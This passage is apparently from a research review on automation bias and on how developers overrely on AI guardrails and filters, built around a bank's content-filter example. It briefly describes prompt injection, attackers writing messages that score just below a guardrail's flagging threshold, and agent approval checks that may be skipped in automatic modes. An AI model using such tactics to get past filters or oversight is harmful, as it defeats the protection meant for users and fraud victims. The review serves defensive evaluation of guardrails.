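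Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka's second experiment suggests that training can reduce it. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction, and some worked in pairs.

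Commission errors fell from 3.84 out of 6 among students who could verify to 2.59 among those who had learned about the errors. Ordering students to verify, reminding them on screen and adding a second person made no reliable difference, and none of the conditions reduced omission errors. The experiment spread 96 individuals and pairs over twelve combinations of conditions, so it could have missed small effects. Training plausibly helped only with commission errors because a trained person can check wrong advice but has no cue to check when the system gives no alert.

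### The first failure after a good run

Students in Skitka's experiment saw errors throughout the session, but an integrator is more likely to see a guardrail work well for weeks before it fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, recreated that situation in a process-control simulation where people diagnosed faults. An aid gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave no advice to one group and wrong advice to another. A control group had no aid.

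People diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort while the aid worked. They lost some of these gains when it gave wrong advice or disappeared, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared could tell that they had to do the job themselves, and they took longer but were only modestly less accurate.

The same difference may apply when the bank's filter doesn't run. If the program shows an error, somebody can see that a judgement is missing. If the program fails open, the integrator sees what looks like a favourable judgement, so the milder kind of failure becomes the more harmful kind. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their confidence is low, which is the idea behind alarms with several levels.

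### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer divides people's dependence on an alarm into compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. A reviewer who refuses a customer's request because the filter flagged it is complying, while an integrator who doesn't look for misses because the filter has flagged nothing is relying.

In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, which falls as false alarms increase. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are safe, which falls as misses increase. A person who reasoned this way could ignore most flags from an oversensitive filter and still trust everything it passed.

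*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two students tracked a target while monitoring a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

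Misses affected only how much students relied on the alarm's silence. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge, which made their tracking somewhat worse, but when the alarm sounded they responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alarm. False alarms affected both students' reliance on silence and their response to the alarm. These students took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm, and their tracking was also worse before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they no longer trusted the silence. The researchers suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may make the whole system seem faulty.

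In Dixon and colleagues' study, students whose alarm often missed failures caught 95% of the ones it missed, whereas Skitka's students caught only 59% of the events their aid failed to announce. The tasks were different, and Dixon and colleagues had told their students which kind of error to expect. Still, the comparison suggests that people can compensate for an alarm that often misses failures, and are more likely to overlook a missed failure when the alarm rarely misses one.

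Dixon's alarms were extreme because each made only one kind of error, and made it constantly. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) used alarms that made both kinds. An earlier conference paper, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler), describes the task. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's readiness to report a 3, compared with trials without a cue.

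Red cues influenced the students about as much whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But the students relied on green cues when red ones were right 95% of the time, and not at all when red ones were right only 75% of the time, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in that case. The students got feedback after every trial, so both kinds of error were equally visible. That weakens the explanation that people notice false alarms more. People may instead fear misses more, and so stop relying on a system after any sign of trouble.

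This experiment also shows that overreliance is not inevitable. The students trusted the tool too little. In every condition, they would have done better by following its cues without looking at the images.

Not every study finds that false alarms damage reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a collision alert. When the researchers lowered its threshold, false alerts rose from 10 to 16 per 80 aircraft and misses fell from 10 to 4. The pilots complied less but did better at their other task, keeping a cursor on target, perhaps because fewer misses let them spend less time watching for traffic themselves. This comparison is closer than Dixon's to the choice an integrator faces, because lowering a guardrail's threshold also reduces misses and adds false alarms.

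### What changes when people can check

In Wiczorek's task, people could always look at the evidence for themselves, but some alarms don't allow this. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how much access to the evidence matters. In these experiments, 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system showed a red or green light for each container of product, and the students decided whether to send the container for rework. They also calculated and placed orders for chemicals.

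In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were bad, from 5% to 81%. As that share increased, the proportion of red lights that were correct rose from 10% to 90%, while the proportion of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 41%.

In the first experiment, the students had no way to check whether an alarm was real. When only 10% of alarms were real, they acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the session. When 70% or more were real, they acted on nearly all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. The researchers point out that this cry-wolf effect was also sensible, because without any other information, ignoring an alarm that is usually wrong produces the most correct decisions. Students with the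 less reliable alarms also placed more orders for chemicals.

In the second experiment, students could inspect a container before deciding, but inspecting took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students usually checked them, and they made the right decision on 98% of them. In the third experiment, the check took almost twice as long, and students checked only a little less often.

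Adding another task in the fourth experiment made a bigger difference. When only 10% of alarms were real, students now ignored most of them, and three of the twelve students in that condition ignored more than 90%. Students also checked fewer green lights. When 93% of green lights were correct, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that competing work draws attention away from an automated task.

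Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they had not designed the experiments to test this. Across the studies, misses consistently make people rely less on the absence of an alarm, while false alarms do so only in some conditions.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence from outside the laboratory. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a high dose, and the doctor can often override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An earlier review of 17 papers, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, gives a range of 49% to 96%. It lists low specificity (many false alarms),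 unclear information and unnecessary interruptions among the likely causes.

Doctors may have been right to override many of these alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. An alert can be accurate about the drug and still be useless for that patient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors judged whether each override was appropriate, and the share they judged appropriate varied greatly by type of alert.

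| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Risks for older patients | 14.3–57% |

An override rate therefore can't measure alarm fatigue by itself. If 90% of a hospital's alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who correctly overrides exactly those alerts has the same override rate as one who endangers patients by overriding 90% of alerts without reading them. Poly and colleagues suggest revising the types of alert that doctors often override for good reason, so that important alerts stand out. A bank that counted how often its reviewer dismissed flags would have the same problem, and would need a second person to read a sample of the dismissed messages.

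### When a check is worth its cost

The main objection to the idea of overreliance is that checking less can be rational. Checking takes time from other work, and a tool that needed constant checking would hardly be worth having. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, draws on earlier research to argue that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low chance of failure. Manzey and colleagues similarly argue that when most alarms are real and nobody can check them, there is little need for a human operator, because the operator would comply with nearly all of them anyway.

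A simple rule captures the objection. Let *q* be the chance that a passed case is a miss, *L* the loss if it is, and *k* the cost of checking. If a check always finds the miss and prevents the loss, it pays when:

*q* × *L* > *k*

At the bank, 100 of the 97,120 passed messages are harmful, so *q* is about 0.1%. Suppose an employee takes a minute to read a message, at a cost of $0.50. Checking passed messages then saves money only if missing a harmful one costs more than about $490.

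For a chatbot that answers questions about card fees, a typical miss might be an embarrassing reply that costs the bank $20. The expected loss per passed message is two cents, so reviewing every passed message would waste money. If the bank puts the same guardrail on an agent that can transfer money, a miss might cost $5,000. At the same error rates, the expected loss is about $5 per passed action, ten times the cost of a check. An integrator who never reviews what the guardrail passes is delegating sensibly with the chatbot but overrelying on the guardrail with the agent, even though the tool and interface are the same.

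By this rule, people can also check too much. In Manzey's experiments, a correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so catching an error was worth four. At the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of ordering chemicals earned a little over one point. When green lights were right 93% of the time, checking one gained an average of 0.07 × 4, or 0.28 points. The students who checked 40% of them were therefore losing points, as were those who kept checking alarms that were false 90% of the time. They may have been cautious because the task was about a chemical plant, where a miss sounds worse than a false alarm.

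For guardrails, the objection has three weaknesses. First, the integrator has to know *q*, which can't be learned just from seeing that the filter flagged nothing. Someone who has never tested the filter on known harmful messages cannot claim to have worked out that checking isn't worthwhile. Second, *q* can change if attackers discover which messages get through. Third, checking takes the integrator's time, but a miss may harm someone else, such as a fraud victim, so skipping the check can be rational for an integrator with a deadline and still be bad overall.

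The rule also treats each check as a separate decision, but a test of the filter informs every later one. Suppose a test costs the bank $1,000 and has a one-in-five chance of revealing that the filter misses 40% of harmful messages instead of 10%. On the low-stakes chatbot, the higher miss rate would mean 300 extra misses per 100,000 messages, costing $6,000. If the bank could fix the problem, the test would save $1,200 on average over the first 100,000 messages and more after that, so it would be worth paying for even though reading every passed message is not.

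### Telling overreliance from sensible delegation

Skipping a check can be sensible, so counting skipped checks isn't enough to demonstrate overreliance. A better experiment would keep the tool's error rates fixed and vary the consequences of a miss. Sensible people would check more as the stakes rose, and people who checked equally little however high the stakes would be overrelying when the stakes were high. The students Manzey tested responded to the accuracy of the alarms and to their own workload, mostly in the direction the rule predicts, but the penalties for errors were the same throughout.

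To isolate the interface's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same information in different forms. If one group checked less, neither the odds nor the stakes could explain the difference. Comparing a bare verdict with a verdict plus a score is a less clean test, because the score adds information about *q*. Developers who checked more after seeing a low score might be using that information well.

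Skitka's students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, yet they tracked the target no better. Paying less attention to the gauges had no measurable benefit, which counts against the idea that they were making a sensible trade. The pilots who shut down an engine acted against their own standard of evidence, which also looks more like bias than calculation.

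For integrators, the most informative record would be of what they knew when they stopped checking. A developer who stops reviewing what a guardrail passes has delegated the job if they first measured its miss rate on the application's own traffic and estimated the consequences of a miss. If they skipped the test because the demonstration worked, they have overrelied on the guardrail, even if it later turns out to be excellent.

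### A pass is a silent alarm

When a guardrail passes a message, it is like an alarm that stays silent. The bank's guardrail passes 97,120 of every 100,000 messages, and in most of those cases nobody sees a verdict because the program carries on. The integrator's main danger is reliance, which means assuming a message is fine because the guardrail didn't flag it. The compliance reviewer has to decide how far to comply with flags, as does a programmer who is constantly asked to approve a coding agent's commands.

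The experiments give some reason to expect a lot of overreliance on guardrails. When 98% of green lights were correct, the students in Manzey's experiments checked almost none of them, even when checks were quick and they had only one other task. An even higher share of the bank's passes, 99.9%, are correct. However, the students were deciding whether to inspect a container in front of them, whereas an integrator relies on a guardrail by not writing a test, not keeping logs or not sampling past traffic. The experiments make it plausible that integrators neglect these precautions, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

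False alarms could make an integrator either more or less likely to check a filter's decisions. Dixon's results suggest that frequent false alarms might make the integrator also doubt the filter's decisions to let messages through. But an integrator, unlike a student in an experiment, can change the threshold. For example, a bank whose customers complain about blocked questions might raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the share of harmful messages caught falls from 90% to 70%.

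| Per 100,000 messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 2,880 | 1,195 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 59% |
| Share of passes that are correct | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 300 |

Complaints would fall. The reviewer would have less than half as many flags to read and would find most of them justified. The messages that passed the filter would look almost as clean as before, although the filter would now miss three times as many harmful ones. The test with 500 known harmful messages would reveal the change, because the filter would miss about 150 of them instead of 50.

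## Does a graded warning work better than a yes or no?

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a real problem is. An ordinary alarm shows green or red, and a likelihood alarm might add yellow for "possibly faulty". If a yes-or-no warning leads people to trust a tool too much, a graded one should help them decide what to check. Researchers have tested this idea on alarms since the 1980s and more recently on AI systems that give advice.

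### Why more levels might help

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988 as an alternative to alarms with only two states. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold low so that it misses few real problems, but this makes most of its alarms false when real problems are rare. People who know how often an alarm is right tend to respond to it at a similar rate. *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) gives the example of a person who acknowledges about 80% of alarms when 80% are real, but only 20% when 20% are real.

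Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they tend to be real, wastes effort when all the alarms look alike. Suppose 20 out of 100 alarms are real. Someone who answers 20 at random catches about four real problems. Now suppose 15 of the alarms are red, 12 of them real, and 85 are yellow, eight of them real. Someone who matches each colour's record answers 12 reds and eight yellows, which is still 20 responses but catches about ten real problems.

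The original experiment had only six students, who completed roughly 8,000 trials, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024). They tracked a target with a joystick while watching a set of numbers, and the graded alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. Sorkin and colleagues used one of their four levels to separate a doubtful "no problem" from a confident one, which matters for guardrails. Most later researchers graded only the alarms and kept silence as a single level.

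Clark and Bustamante tested 40 students on a simulated flight. The students kept the aircraft level, managed its fuel and decided whether to acknowledge engine alarms, which were real either 10% or 90% of the time. Graded alarms, called likelihood alarms, made their decisions more accurate, especially when only 10% of alarms were real. That is encouraging for the bank's compliance reviewer, since only 31% of the filter's flags are correct.

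### Two, three and four levels

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) asked whether more warning levels bring more benefits in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. They gave 44 master's students the two tasks from Manzey's simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals and responding to an alarm system. The alarm judged 100 containers, 30 of which were bad. The students had five seconds per container to decide whether to click "repair", without being able to look inside. A correct order earned them 1.5 points, and a wrong decision about a container lost them two points.

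Each student worked with an alarm that had two, three or four levels, counting green. All three alarms were equally good at telling bad containers from good ones, and each flagged 68 containers. They differed only in how they labelled those 68. After a practice round, the researchers told the students how often each colour was right.

| Alarm | Colour | Share of containers that were bad | Alerts the students answered |
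|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three warning levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from making fewer unnecessary repairs. The researchers found no reliable difference in misses, which they call the more safety-relevant error, or in the number of chemical orders students completed.

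The table shows why the number of misses barely fell. About 29 of the 68 flagged containers were bad. With three levels, 14 of those were red and 15 were yellow, and the students ignored three-quarters of all yellow containers. Since they couldn't see inside, they must have skipped bad yellow containers about as often as good ones. On that assumption, going from two levels to three cut unnecessary repairs from about 22 to 11, but students still left about 12 flagged bad containers unrepaired, down from about 13. With four levels it would have been about nine. Groups of around 15 students per alarm are too small to show reliably whether a drop of that size is real.

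Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of the four-level alarm. Students responded to red alerts and most amber ones, but treated yellow almost exactly like green, so they may have mentally reduced the four levels to two. If so, the extra levels helped by raising the students' threshold for responding rather than by conveying finer information, and an ordinary two-level alarm with that threshold should work just as well.

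The scoring rules make this plausible. Students lost two points for either kind of error, so the best policy was to repair a container whenever it was more likely bad than good. A student who followed that policy would have made about 29 wrong decisions on flagged containers with the original two-level alarm. The number would have been about 17 with three levels, with four, or with a two-level alarm set at the boundary between yellow and amber.

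The Berlin laboratory later ran the missing comparison with 60 students. Students who used the plain alarm with the higher threshold missed fewer bad containers than students with any of the other alarms, including the four-level one, even though the alarm itself let more bad containers through. About two-thirds of its alerts were real, so the students responded to all of them. Ten of the 14 students with the four-level alarm ignored nearly every yellow warning. This time the three-level alarm had no significant advantage over the ordinary two-level one.

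This result applies to the bank only if a reviewer has to act on each flag and has started to skip them. A higher threshold reduced total misses only because the students had been ignoring so many alerts at the lower one. If the bank's program blocks every flagged message automatically, a higher threshold lets more harmful messages through. Another reason for caution is that bad containers were far more common in the plant than harmful messages are at the bank.

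### When people can look for themselves

The students in these experiments had to guess whether an alarm was right, but the bank's reviewer can check by reading the message. Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect almost disappears when people can check an alarm quickly, so a graded alarm has less room to improve on a yes-or-no one.

Wiczorek and colleagues report an earlier experiment in the same simulated plant that compared a two-level alarm system with a three-level one. When students could not check the alarms, they answered about 70% of those from the two-level system. With the three-level system, they answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. When students could check by opening a picture of the container's contents, they checked 92% of the two-level system's alarms. With the three-level system, they checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37%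 of the red alarms, and made repairs for most of the other red alarms without looking.

Both groups who could check made equally few wrong decisions. The graded alarm's advantage was in the other task, because students who skipped some checks had more time to place orders. Graded warnings would therefore probably save time for a reviewer who reads what the filter flags. The reviewer would also read fewer of the top-level flags, which is sensible if that label is accurate but risky if it is often wrong.

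Some studies found no benefit. Colcombe reports four experiments with a cockpit traffic display in which likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a low threshold. The published study by Wickens and Colcombe also varied the number of alert levels and is one of the few that found no advantage over a plain alarm. Its levels stood for the distance between aircraft, so they may have worked more like Microsoft's severity ratings than like a statement of confidence. Schuler describes a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which people searched a simulated display for enemy submarines. Likelihood information changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target, but it did not make them better at telling targets from noise.

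### Which number should a person see?

A product can also show uncertainty by reporting its overall reliability. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) uses the example of an airport scanner to explain why it matters which number is reported. The scanner detects 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. When the alarm sounds, there is a 16% chance that the bag is dangerous, but an officer might think the chance is 95%.

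The cause is the same as at the bank. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain threats and 9,900 are harmless. The scanner flags 95 of the threats and 495 of the harmless bags, so about 16% of the flagged bags contain a threat. To calculate that figure from the detection rate, the officer would also have to know how common threats are.

Sixty students took part in Du and colleagues' experiment. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while a detector searched photographs from drones for a person, who counted as a threat. They could see either the circle or the photographs but not both, so every check cost them time on the other task. Each student worked with a weaker detector and a stronger one. One group learned the detector's overall accuracy, another its predictive values (how often its alarms and its silences were right), and another its detection rates (how many threats it caught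 and how many safe scenes it passed). These are the results for the weaker detector:

| Information given | Silences accepted without a check | Correct decisions about threats | Average score per trial, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 74% of the time overall | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| 54% of alarms and 92% of silences are right | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Catches 87% of threats, passes 69% of safe scenes | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |

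Across both detectors, students who knew the overall accuracy or the predictive values had higher total scores than those who knew the detection rates, because they did better on the circle task. The information had no significant effect on how well students found threats, how much they trusted the detector, or how often they followed an alarm without checking. Its main effect on checking was that students who knew the predictive values skipped the check far more often when the detector raised no alarm.

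Du and colleagues call this reliance more appropriate because it came close to 92%, the share of silences that were right. By that standard, a person should check about eight silences in every hundred, but the students had no way of knowing which eight. Silences that look the same are either all worth checking or all not worth checking. The higher scores are better evidence that the students were right to check less, although they depend on how many points the researchers gave for each task.

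An integrator needs different numbers for different decisions. At the bank, 99.9% of passed messages are harmless. That is the right figure for deciding whether to read the next one, and there is probably little need to. It is a poor measure of whether the filter works, because a filter that flagged nothing would still score 99%. Overall accuracy is even worse, because the bank's filter is right about 97.9% of messages and a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 99%. To compare two guardrails or choose a threshold, the integrator needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which are the same kind of number that Du and colleagues advise designers not to show to operators.

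Du and colleagues had no group that received no information, so their experiment can't show whether any of these numbers is better than none. Schuler's follow-up made that comparison with 78 people. One group learned nothing about the detector in advance, one saw its predictive values as percentages, and one saw them as frequencies, such as "30 out of 40". There was good reason to expect frequencies to help. In a 1998 experiment that Schuler cites, physicians worked out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They got it right in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with frequencies.

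Neither format significantly improved the total score or the detection of threats. However, more of the people who saw frequencies stopped checking when the detector was silent. In the last quarter of the session, ten of the 26 people in that group almost always accepted the detector's silence without checking, compared with five who saw percentages and four who saw neither. A threat was present in a quarter of those silences. The data for the group that saw neither format came from one of Schuler's earlier experiments, which weakens the comparison. Still, a format that makes a number easier to understand may also make people more willing to stop checking.

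### Confidence scores and hedged answers

AI decision aids can attach a confidence score to each piece of advice, which is closer to what a guardrail could do with its own scores. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested such scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions were no better. They also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so they could not improve on its advice.

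At the bank, the outcome would depend on what information the reviewer has that the filter lacks. The filter might give "I'm going to kill whoever designed this app" an uncertain score. A reviewer who sees only that sentence may also be unable to tell whether it is a threat, but one who can see that the customer has just complained about a frozen login screen could decide in seconds.

People also learn from experience, which may influence them more than a displayed score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. An integrator may therefore give little weight to a low score on one passed message after weeks in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

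Chatbots can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. Reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for both "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I would answer it's", and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All of these figures are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the smaller differences may mean little. But the gap between 4% and 92% shows that wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer.

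Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on people who looked up medical questions with an AI search engine. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), they measured the accuracy of people's answers and asked them about their reliance on the AI. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, report that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance when the AI was wrong, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

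More recent work has weakened the case for hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedges lowered both confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy, so people became more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike. The effect of hedging also depends on language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), the models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers, and their risk of overreliance was 1.5 times as high.

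Explaining why the AI is uncertain doesn't seem to make a graded warning work better. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some people read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some read an explanation of its verdict, and some read neither. All three groups were about equally confident in their own decisions and reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. The AI's certainty affected people's confidence only slightly. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

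### Trust, checking and accuracy

Many of these studies measured what people believed or accepted, which doesn't show whether they checked anything. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from an AI model that was wrong half the time. People could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding, and the researchers logged what they did.

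A quarter of the participants saw answers with no display of uncertainty. The others saw the same answers with one of three displays: a bar that showed a single uncertainty score, a diagram that scored each step of the argument, or red shading on words that the model had been less likely to generate.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI (1–5) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
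|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The displays did not significantly change people's confidence in the AI or the accuracy of their answers. But people who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often, and the researchers found no sign that the extra agreement was concentrated on its correct answers. Showing a score for each step led people to check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

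Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. People who saw it searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, which gives this explanation some support. Although they chose better when to check, their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who checked more often and less selectively.

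In this experiment, the model's uncertainty scores were often too low when it was wrong, which limited how useful any display of them could be. The three displays also differed in their calculations, graphics and level of detail, so it's unclear which of these differences changed people's behaviour. An integrator who wants to know whether a dashboard encourages checking would do better to log the checks than to ask users whether they trust the guardrail, because asking could easily miss a fall like the one in link clicks.

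### Highlighted code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code written by an AI tool. The code had no highlights, highlights on the parts the model had been least likely to generate, or highlights on the parts a separate model predicted a programmer would edit.

Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting the code that the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting, as *HiLDe* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. A model may split its probability between two good variable names, such as `total` and `sum`, and it may give a very high probability to a common mistake. The probability a model gives a word is therefore a weak signal of whether the word is wrong.

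*HiLDe* presents a design that tries to separate harmless choices from important ones. The design highlights places where the model was uncertain and an alternative would change what the code means, and it shows the programmer those alternatives with short explanations.

Guardrails have a similar problem. The probability a guard gives to the word "unsafe" is how likely the guard is to output that word, and guard models are often poorly calibrated. Reviewers would get more from a score that predicted which verdicts a careful person would overturn. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study also asked to set the highlighting threshold themselves and to see explanations. Both requests seem reasonable, but people in the experiment with medical questions could adjust the threshold for shaded words, and the shading still didn't improve their answers.

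### Graded flags and graded passes

The evidence for graded displays is strongest for choosing which alerts to check when there isn't time to check them all. Suppose the bank's reviewer has to confirm each flag before the program blocks the message. The filter could divide its 2,880 flags into 700 red ones, of which 630 are harmful, and 2,180 yellow ones, of which 270 are harmful. If the reviewer, like Wiczorek's students, read every red flag and 23% of the yellow ones, about 210 harmful messages would go unread. A reviewer who read the same number of flags chosen at random, without levels, would leave about 525 harmful messages unread.

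That is a large gain for the same amount of work. But it also creates a predictable weak spot, because the harmful messages that go unread are now all yellow. An attacker who learned to write messages that score just above the threshold would have a good chance of being ignored. If the reviewer has time to read everything, the levels save effort but probably won't reduce errors.

Dividing flags into red and yellow doesn't help with the 100 harmful messages that the filter passed, because every pass still looks the same. Unchecked passes are the integrator's main risk. To show how uncertain they are, the guardrail would have to grade its passes too, as Sorkin and colleagues did for cases where their alarm did not sound. Suppose the 1,000 passed messages with the highest scores include 40 of the 100 misses. Reading those 1,000 would find all 40, while reading 1,000 passes at random would find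 about one.

Integrators might not read graded warnings. The experiments give little reason to think that a better display would be enough, since predictive values, frequencies and scored arguments all led some people to check less. Those people also had to make a decision on a screen every few seconds or minutes. Integrators have no such screen, and a doubtful score may sit in a log they have no particular reason to open.

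## Do software developers behave like the operators in these experiments?

The experiments on alarms and decision aids tested people who were looking at verdicts, but integrators rarely look at them. We need to know how developers themselves behave before applying the results to integrators.

### Almost nobody has studied integrators

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that interviewed, surveyed or tested developers who integrate guardrails to see whether they change thresholds, log scores or add human review. It also found no experiment that gave these developers different versions of a guardrail's interface and measured how much they checked afterwards. The search may have missed relevant studies, but direct evidence is at best very scarce.

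A few works address related questions but don't measure anyone's behaviour. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) presents a method for "guardrail engineers", here meaning people who write safety instructions into a model's prompt. The method estimates how much each instruction helps and how certain that estimate is. The researchers tried it on data about résumés and criminal reoffending, and added decoy instructions that a good method should reject. These trials evaluated the method's choices but did not measure whether engineers who saw the uncertainty would test more.

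Companies that sell security services often warn that guardrails make customers complacent. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, the chief executive of Mindgard says that organisations that don't test their guardrails in the real application risk "a false sense of protection". The interview discusses how attackers get past guardrails, which researchers can measure, but it has no data on what customers believe or which checks they skip, so the warning remains an assertion.

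Advice about AI-written software has a similar gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews writing on vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and an AI system writes it. The review counted 272 mentions of safeguards across 151 sources. The source only recommended the safeguard in 149 of these mentions, described it in use in 85, and evaluated it empirically in 38.

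### What developers leave in their code

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from developers' files. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub, each starred (bookmarked) by at least 100 users. They read the code, settings, documentation and tests, and recorded a control or a test only if they could point to it in the files.

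In 156 of the projects, the agent could send data or trigger actions over the network, and 143 of these had some form of approval or authorisation control. Not every such control requires a person's approval, since the researchers' examples include an access token that protects part of a program. Tests were less common, especially tests that imitate an attacker.

| Tests found in the files | Projects (of 157) |
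|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 |
| Security or safety tests | 95 |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like material | 78 |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or other attack tests | 8 |

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a prompt injection hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The last two rows overlap in their definitions, so eight may be an undercount of the projects with attack tests. In 45 projects, the researchers saw a way for untrusted material to influence a later action. Developers most needed attack tests in these projects, but if only eight projects had them, at least 37 of the 45 had none.

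These developers seem to have added controls much more readily than they tested whether attacks could get past them. This looks like overreliance, but attack tests are also hard to write, some teams may keep theirs private, and some projects may be too low in stakes to justify the work. The interface of a bought product probably doesn't explain the lack of testing, because the controls in the researchers' examples are part of the projects' own code. If developers also leave their own controls untested, a vendor's tool showing only a verdict can't be the whole cause.

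Dai and colleagues also found 123 projects in which an action that the program checks in ordinary interactive use might be possible without that check in another mode, such as an automatic one. They call these cases candidates for review and do not claim that they are confirmed vulnerabilities. A developer who has watched the check work on screen could easily assume that it covers every mode, and would have to read the code or test the other modes to find out whether it does.

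### Teams that keep people involved

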